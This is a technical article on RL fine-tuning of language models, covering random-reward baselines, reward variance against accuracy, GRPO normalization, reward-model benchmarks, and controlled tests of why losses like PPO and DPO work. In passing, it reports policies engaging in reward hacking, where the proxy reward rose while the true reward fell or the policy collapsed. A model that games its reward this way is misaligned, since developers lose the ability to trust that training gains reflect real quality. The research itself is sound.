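Developers can use random rewards as a baseline without knowing why they raise scores. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so the information in the correct answers accounts for only about 7.7 points of the gain. Rewarding boxed answers raised the score by 13.8 points over the untrained model, less than random rewards did.

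Researchers should therefore compare a gain under a true reward with a random-reward baseline before attributing the gain to the reward. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines, along with tests on several model families. The baseline should use the same model, prompt, algorithm and number of updates as the true-reward run. It should also use several seeds, with the average reported as well as the best run, because one lucky or unlucky run could change the conclusion.

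Even then, subtracting one gain from the other gives only a rough estimate of the reward's contribution, because the two kinds of training can change the model in different ways. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to use code in nearly every response when trained with random rewards. With correct rewards, it used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

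## Reward models that are less accurate but train better

Training on random rewards raised a model's test score, even though such rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. Ordinary reward models do contain this information, yet in several experiments a less accurate one trained a better language model. One cause is that training can progress faster with a less accurate reward model, so the language model is ahead when the training budget runs out. This effect of speed differs from implicit regularization, although both can produce the same table of results.

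### Accuracy and reward variance

A reward model's accuracy is the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order, regardless of how far apart their scores are. Reward variance measures that distance. It is the variance of the model's scores across the current policy's responses to the same prompt, and it equals half the average squared difference between two such scores.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that low reward variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. Suppose a policy gives a good response with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and the reward model scores the good one higher by some gap. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the good response's logit is

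p(1 − p) · gap.

At p = 0.1, the gradient is 0.09 times the gap. The reward model is perfectly accurate whether the gap is 1 or 0.01, but learning is a hundred times slower with the smaller gap. Under gradient flow, p rises from 10% to 50% in about 13 units of time when the gap is 1, and in about 1,330 units when it is 0.01. With the smaller gap, the objective is nearly flat because changing the policy barely changes the expected reward.

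The general theorem covers any language model that writes token by token. As the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. In the example, the smaller gap cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000, which raises the bound about 22-fold and the actual time 100-fold.

A large reward gap between two responses doesn't help if the policy almost never gives one of them. If the probability of that response is 0.0001, a gap of 1 produces a gradient of only 0.0001. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another hardly at all.

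Errors in how a reward model ranks responses can matter less for training than the sizes of the gaps between its scores. Suppose a policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and people value them at 1, 0.1 and 0. A perfectly accurate reward model scores them 0.01, 0.001 and 0. A less accurate one scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, so it ranks one of the three pairs incorrectly. If each response has its own logit, the average value to people initially rises about 83 times faster with the less accurate model.

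### Experiments with a known true reward

Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward, like the gold models in earlier experiments. They relabeled about 33,000 preference pairs with it and trained five proxy reward models on them. The proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy rather than UltraFeedback, a public data set. They also made a flattened version of the true reward by shrinking its scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts, which leaves every ranking correct.

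They then trained Pythia-2.8B on each reward with RLOO, which scores a response by comparing its reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The table leaves out two proxies with intermediate values.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
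| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy beat training on the true reward itself. Each epoch covered only half of the prompts, so this lead lasted about one pass through the data. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

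The way the rewards were scaled helps explain why training with the true reward was slow. Each reward had the same total variance across responses to 500 prompts, but differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for about 26% of the true reward's variance, compared with 63% for the proxy in the top row. The rest came from differences between prompts, which don't indicate which response a policy should prefer.

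Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller policies and other settings. The table shows the correlation, across reward models, between each property and the gains after one epoch.

| Setup | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | Accuracy on the policy's responses and true gain | Variance and accuracy combined, and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
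| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Reward variance predicted well how fast the proxy reward rose, but outside the main experiment it predicted the true reward much less well. These correlations are also imprecise because there were so few reward models. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor in every row, which makes sense because fast progress on a proxy helps only if the proxy is fairly accurate.

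Tests with four public reward models are consistent with this. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but never the largest gains in the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy. The table shows gains in the true reward for three 1-billion-parameter policies and each reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test.

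| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia | Llama-3.2 | Llama-3.2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

### Faster optimization or regularization?

Regularization changes which solution training favors, while faster optimization only shortens the time needed to reach the same one. In the two-response example, 1,330 units of training with a gap of 0.01 give exactly the same policy as 13.3 units with a gap of 1. A developer could remove the difference by training longer or raising the learning rate.

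After equal training, the policy with the smaller gap is closer to where it started, as if training had stopped early. The accurate but flat reward therefore regularizes more strongly, which is why the less accurate reward trains better. This is the opposite of cases where early stopping protects a model from a flawed objective.

With a KL penalty, shrinking the rewards also changes the exact solution. At β = 0.05, the value in Razin and colleagues' experiments, the optimal policy almost always gives the good response when the reward gap is 1, but only 12% of the time when the gap is 0.01, and more training would not raise this. On half of the prompts, the flattened reward's optimum was therefore almost the same as the starting model. However, the theorem also holds without a KL penalty, and changing β did not noticeably alter the experimental trends, so slow training still seems to be an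 important cause.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant did not help in preliminary tests. Razin and colleagues point out that when the true gradient is tiny, this also amplifies the sampling noise.

However, accurate reward models usually left the policy closer to the reference model for the same gain in true reward. A developer with a limited number of training steps might therefore prefer a less accurate reward model, while one who wants to limit KL divergence might prefer an accurate one.

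### The accuracy paradox

In an earlier study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best language models on all three tasks tested: relevance, factuality and completeness. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with separate reward models for each task. Training the reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness.

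Chen and colleagues argue that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones keep training stable and flexible. They base this on how rewards and KL divergence changed during training. The table compares the best-performing reward model with the most accurate one for T5-small.

| Task | Average reward | Variability of reward | Average KL divergence | Variability of KL divergence |
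|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Factuality | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Completeness | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |

No column has the same pattern on all three tasks, so these trends don't support a single explanation. If the best reward models worked by regularizing, for example, they should have kept KL divergence lower, but they did so only on the relevance task.

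The evidence for the paradox itself is also limited. The reward models that scored the final answers were 70–78% accurate, barely more accurate than the best ones used in training. Picking the best result also favors moderate accuracy, because many reward models are moderately accurate and only one is the most accurate. If 20 reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate would produce the best result only one time in 20.

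In both studies, accuracy alone does not predict the result of training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, while Razin and colleagues attribute it to slow optimization. Rewards were more variable on two of the three tasks, which fits Razin and colleagues' variance explanation, but the factuality task does not fit it. This is a weak test because Chen and colleagues measured how much rewards varied during training, not how much they varied among the initial policy's responses to a single prompt.

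### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that initial variance is not the only factor that affects training. It studies policies that are much more likely to give a mediocre response than the best one. Policy gradient training scales each response's update by its probability, so the mediocre response can gain probability at the best one's expense, and training then stalls. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low reward prevents the stall.

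For example, suppose the best response has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, a mediocre one has a probability of 0.89 and a reward of 0.8, and a bad one has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of −1. The reward variance is 0.29. Once training has eliminated the bad response, the variance falls to about 0.0004 if the best one still has a probability of 0.01. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the initial variance is 0.04, but training moves straight towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved this way can be arbitrarily large when the best response is rare enough.

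Here too, the less accurate reward only speeds up training, at least when each response has its own logit, because the correct reward would eventually lead to the same response. But if the model represents the best and mediocre responses in opposing ways, training on the correct reward may never reach the best one.

Shang and colleagues also tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts gains in the true reward, using 13 reward models to train four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They tried a modified accuracy measure that ignores a ranking error if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average, since such a response is unlikely to gain probability. The modified measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy, and some were negative.

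### Normalizing rewards within a group

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which in the two-response example is 0.3 times the gap, so the average gradient becomes 0.3 regardless of the gap's size. With exact scores, this normalization therefore removes the slowdown from small gaps, including on the prompts that Razin and colleagues flattened.

Real scores contain noise, and normalization amplifies it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per group, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Suppose one response is truly better by 0.01 and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The better response then scores higher only 53% of the time, and the other 47% of updates are just as large but favor the worse response. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that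 the noise in GRPO's gradient estimate grows as reward variance shrinks.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation of the rewards improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward model was trained on human comparisons. It made little difference when rewards were rare but noise-free. Normalization can also help. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats it as an automatic step size and found the most consistent gains in the middle of training on mathematics problems.

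When a model trains on many prompts and can't solve all of them, normalization may change the optimum as well as the training speed. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the success probability p instead of p itself. With exact averages, this function is 2 · arcsin(√p), so a small improvement counts about five times as much on a prompt with 1% success as on one with 50%.

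Normalization also doesn't prevent training from stalling on mediocre responses. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both let it learn both. In some other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

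### Choosing a reward model

Best-of-n sampling avoids the slowdown because it uses only the ranking of the candidates. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, however small the gaps between scores. Accuracy should therefore predict best-of-n results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. Scores on the benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results but only partly predicted PPO results. PPO worked much less well when the reward model and policy came from different model lineages, which fits the finding that the best reward model depends on the policy. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), by contrast, scores had a higher rank correlation with PPO results (0.37) than with best-of-n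 results (0.26).

Benchmark scores can mislead for reasons other than slow training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark accuracy, but a Qwen3-8B policy improved when trained with one and collapsed when trained with the other. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, so the collapse came from reward hacking rather than a flat objective.

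RewardBench 2 includes questions with several correct answers, partly in response to Razin and colleagues' work. It checks whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among correct ones. But multiplying every score by 0.01 would shrink the reward variance without changing the result. Measuring reward variance also requires samples from the policy that a developer plans to train, and the benchmark's responses come from a fixed collection. Razin and colleagues used ten responses to each of 500 prompts, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

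## How to test why a loss works

Benchmark scores can mislead developers about which reward model to use and researchers about why a training method works. A common mistake is to prove that the optimum of a new loss has some desirable property, train a model that never reaches that optimum, and then credit the property when the model beats one trained on an older loss. Even if the proof is correct and the model is better, this doesn't show that the property caused the improvement.

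### What the credit requires

A proof that the optimum of a loss has some property explains the loss's gain only if several conditions are met. The proof's assumptions must hold in the experiment, and the property must help with the intended goal. The trained model must have enough of the property to matter, even though it is not at the optimum. Removing only the property must also remove the gain. The proof and a higher benchmark score don't establish most of these conditions.

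Even well-known proofs can rest on assumptions that fail. The usual justification for DPO is that it has the same optimum as two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this equivalence depends on an unstated assumption that the optimal RLHF policy prefers the responses people preferred.

For example, suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 10%, and people favor the preferred one 80% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by four, from 0.1 to 0.4, so it still gives the rejected response more often. Moving from the reference model to this policy lowers the DPO loss on the pair from 0.693 to 0.223. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the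 model now favors the better response.

### Seven controls

The most direct test is to optimize the same loss more exactly. If the optimum explains the method's success, results should improve, or at least hold steady, as training gets closer to it. If they get worse, the method worked for some other reason. Machine translation had a similar result, where exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty one. An improvement is consistent with the optimum explaining the success but doesn't confirm it, because the more exact method may differ in other ways too.

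Researchers can also give the old loss the same tuning and stopping rule as the new one. When Rice and colleagues did this for adversarial training, nearly all of the apparent gain from the TRADES loss vanished. Any gain that remains comes from the new loss, but not necessarily from the property in the proof.

If early stopping or a limited search seems to act as a regularizer, one test is to replace it with an explicit penalty. In beam search, penalties on improbable tokens stopped wide beams from harming translations. When the replacement works, it shows something that the procedure was contributing. A failure is harder to interpret, because the penalty may not reproduce the procedure's effect well.

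Another control is to hold the suspected property fixed. If the difference between two methods disappears, the property probably caused it. In translation, for example, exact search did as well as beam search once both produced output of the same length. If the effect remains, something else caused it. In contrastive learning, encoders that could not lose information still learned better representations, so preserving more information could not be the reason.

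Researchers can test how much a method learns from its labels or rewards by replacing them with noise, as they did with coin-flip rewards for a mathematics model. If the noise removes the whole signal, any gain that remains comes from something else. Partial noise can leave enough signal to learn from. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and reversed 10% of the answer checker's verdicts in two runs, which kept 91% and 106% of the gain from accurate verdicts. The model was still learning from the verdicts, because reversing a fraction ε of them multiplies the average reward gap between right and wrong answers by 1 − 2ε. That leaves 80% of the gap at ε = 0.1 and none at ε = 0.5.

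Two losses can move a model by different distances, so a fair test compares their scores at equal KL divergence from the reference model. If one loss gives higher scores at every distance, it moves the model in a better direction. If the scores match, the losses differ only in how far they move the model, which a developer could change by adjusting β or the length of training. On mathematics problems, this test showed little difference between the correct KL gradient and a common biased one.

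Adding training data tests whether a method works by preventing overfitting. For example, stopping adversarial training early no longer helped once there were enough generated images, so the benefit came mainly from a shortage of data. If a method's advantage persists as the data grow, the cause is more likely the objective or the labels, as when student models copy a weak teacher's mistakes.

### Two losses and two stopping rules

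Even a small experiment can expose a false explanation. Suppose researchers train a new loss with a carefully tuned stopping point and compare it with the published result for an old loss, which used a default one. The missing combinations could look like this:

| Loss | Default stopping | Tuned stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 68% |
| New | 66% | 68% |

The researchers would report a gain of 8 points, from 60% to 68%. Tuning when to stop training for both losses removes the gain. The new loss is still 6 points better with default stopping, so it may be easier to use, but it seems to provide regularization that early stopping could also provide.

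The same experiment could instead give these results:

| Loss | Default stopping | Tuned stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 64% |
| New | 66% | 70% |

The reported gain is now 10 points, 4 from the stopping rule and 6 from the loss. The new loss leads by 6 points under either stopping rule, so the choice of rule can't explain that 6-point lead. An untested difference, such as the learning rate, still could.

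Each combination needs several runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and each combination is averaged over three runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gain of 6 points would be clear but a gain of 2 would not.

### PPO and its implementation details

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind on PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Both algorithms try to keep each new policy close to the last one. TRPO limits the KL divergence between them, while PPO clips the ratios of their action probabilities. PPO usually earns more reward than TRPO, and researchers generally credited clipping.

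The standard PPO code also contained nine details that the PPO paper barely described or left out. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of these details, tuning the learning rate for each combination. Rescaling rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and starting the network from specially chosen weights each had a significant effect on reward.

They then trained both algorithms with and without the details on three simulated robots. Each entry in the table is the average total reward of at least 80 trained agents.

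| Algorithm | Extra details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with its implementation details and TRPO without them. PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the details, PPO's lead falls to 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and it trails by 224 on Humanoid. When neither has them, their scores differ by less than 100 points on every task.

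Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the details matter more than the choice of algorithm. Their results support this, but their further claim that the algorithm has no significant effect fits Hopper better than Humanoid. They also searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and gave it a schedule for its KL limit, while PPO used the details from the standard code. Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from this extra search.

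They also trained PPO without clipping, again searching for the best combination of details. It scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Ordinary PPO was clearly better only on Walker2d.

Clipping may matter so little because it doesn't affect the first update of each round, and in later updates it removes a sample's gradient only after that sample's ratio has passed the limit. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the optimizer and its step size. In the Humanoid runs, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence stayed small. Implicit regularization by the optimizer thus helped keep the policy close to the old one.

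The learning rates support this explanation. The best policy learning rates without clipping were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for ordinary PPO, so smaller steps may have served the same purpose as clipping.

Clipping can matter more when the training data are out of date. Hou made 32 updates on each batch of responses. Final accuracy was 52–54% with either of two kinds of clipping, about the same as with fresh data, but 46–49% without clipping. All runs used the same learning rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether smaller steps would have worked as well as clipping. Each method had only two runs.

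### Preference losses under equal tuning

Tuning can matter more than whether a developer uses DPO at all. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, equivalent to an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison. DPO improved on the starting model by only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO.

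A new loss could therefore appear to beat DPO because the DPO baseline had poor settings. Choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss doesn't solve this problem, because on average their chat performance was about 60% of the way from the best to the worst. Copying settings from another data set is also risky. For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best settings for one preference data set were the worst of the nine tested on another.

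Two losses with the same settings are not necessarily tuned equally well. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares a new loss, HyPO, with DPO using identical settings from an existing DPO recipe. This isolates the effect of changing the loss at those settings, but either loss might do better with others.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses separately, trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine preference training with ordinary fine-tuning and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the two stages and added a β to both losses, so all eight methods had the same structure.

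Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The other four are pointwise and push each score up or down separately. The table gives win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR summaries and for an 8-billion-parameter one on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Loss | Type | TL;DR | ArenaHard |
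|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On TL;DR, seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of one another. Tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate there by 43.4 points, so an untuned comparison would have made ASFT look far worse than it is.

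On ArenaHard, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise losses would take the top four places only one time in 70. The same separation appeared with a Mistral model and on mathematics with a 14B Qwen model, but not with a 7B Qwen model. The confidence intervals of the pairwise losses overlap, so the data don't show that SimPO is better than DPO.

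Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test, using the scoring formulas from two other methods in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The pairwise versions again did better. On a plot of win rate against KL divergence for the 8-billion-parameter model, they reached higher win rates, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

The cause may lie in the loss itself. Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair doesn't change a pairwise loss, but it does change a pointwise one. A model trained with a pointwise loss may therefore use capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt instead of ranking difficult pairs. Smaller experiments support this idea, but it remains a hypothesis.

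*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on grade-school math problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With five runs per loss, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO scored highest, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%.

These results are weaker evidence about the losses than they seem, because Li used default settings instead of tuning each loss. SimPO takes the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses, multiplies it by β, and subtracts a target margin γ. With Li's values, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a pair meets the target only when this difference exceeds 5, which means the preferred response's tokens must be, on average, about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. The best settings that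 Gorbatovski and colleagues found for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model require a factor of only about 2.2.

A lack of significant winners also doesn't mean all the losses are equally good. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points in Li's test, but the difference missed the strict significance threshold used for 19 comparisons. The result at 7 billion parameters is uncertain too, because a software bug gave repeated runs the same data order and therefore the same scores.

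Some papers that introduce new losses report gains even over a tuned baseline. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports that its loss consistently beat the best SimPO results from several rounds of careful tuning, though it scored slightly below another variant, AlphaDPO, on one Llama model. An independent comparison that tuned every loss equally would be stronger evidence.

Two losses can work differently even when they lead to similar scores. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with six methods. Five of the resulting models scored between 7.28 and 7.39 on MT-Bench, a conversation test on which the starting model scored 7.35. But inside the model, KTO made preferred and rejected responses easier to separate with a linear classifier and DPO made them harder to separate, changes that MT-Bench was too coarse to detect.

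### An advantage that survived

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tests whether GRPO's advantage comes from its choice of training data. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all sampled answers are right or all are wrong, so it automatically concentrates on prompts of intermediate difficulty. If this explains its success, a simpler method should do as well when trained on the same prompts.

The simpler method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples answers from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a counting task with 73 to 100 prompts, searching over 27 runs for RFT but using one published recipe almost unchanged for GRPO. The table gives accuracy on new problems, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 67.3%.

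| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Only prompts that the starting model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% |

GRPO led by 8 to 11 points on all three sets, even though RFT had more tuning. Before training, Chaudhry predicted that restricting RFT to the prompts in the last row would recover most of GRPO's advantage. But RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on those prompts than when trained on the mixed set, so explicitly selecting the data that GRPO selects implicitly did not reproduce GRPO's benefit.

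Noise did not reproduce the improvement either. GRPO's accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and to 63.7% with rewards for stating any final answer, though each control had only one run. GRPO made a single update per batch here, so clipping could not have affected the results.

Sampling again from the model as it improves explains part of the gap. When RFT drew its answers in three rounds, each from the latest model, it closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on the restricted set. GRPO draws new samples 300 times and also learns from wrong answers. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so the cause of GRPO's advantage on this task is still partly unknown.

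### Objections

Researchers often can't compute the exact solution, but they can vary how exact the optimization is, for instance by widening a search, drawing more samples or training for longer. A short series of such tests could make exact optimization look better than it is, because best-of-n sampling, for example, often improves at first and gets worse only with many more samples. Testing on small problems with a known solution avoids this difficulty, but large networks may behave differently.

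An explicit regularizer is also rarely equivalent to an implicit one. Even in least squares, early stopping doesn't exactly match an ordinary ridge penalty. Penalties on the weights failed to replace early stopping in adversarial training, but this shows only that those penalties don't have the same effect. Early stopping could still be a regularizer. This control is therefore more informative when it succeeds than when it fails.

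Tuning each loss equally also takes a lot of compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days. Researchers could reduce this by using short runs to discard poor settings for each loss, then training only the best ones to the end. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. But short runs could unfairly favor a loss that learns quickly and then overfits.

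A developer choosing between two losses for one model and data set needs only a fair comparison. Knowing why the better loss works matters when the setup changes. If it works because training ends early, a faster optimizer or a longer run could remove its advantage. If it works because it prevents overfitting, more data could remove that advantage.
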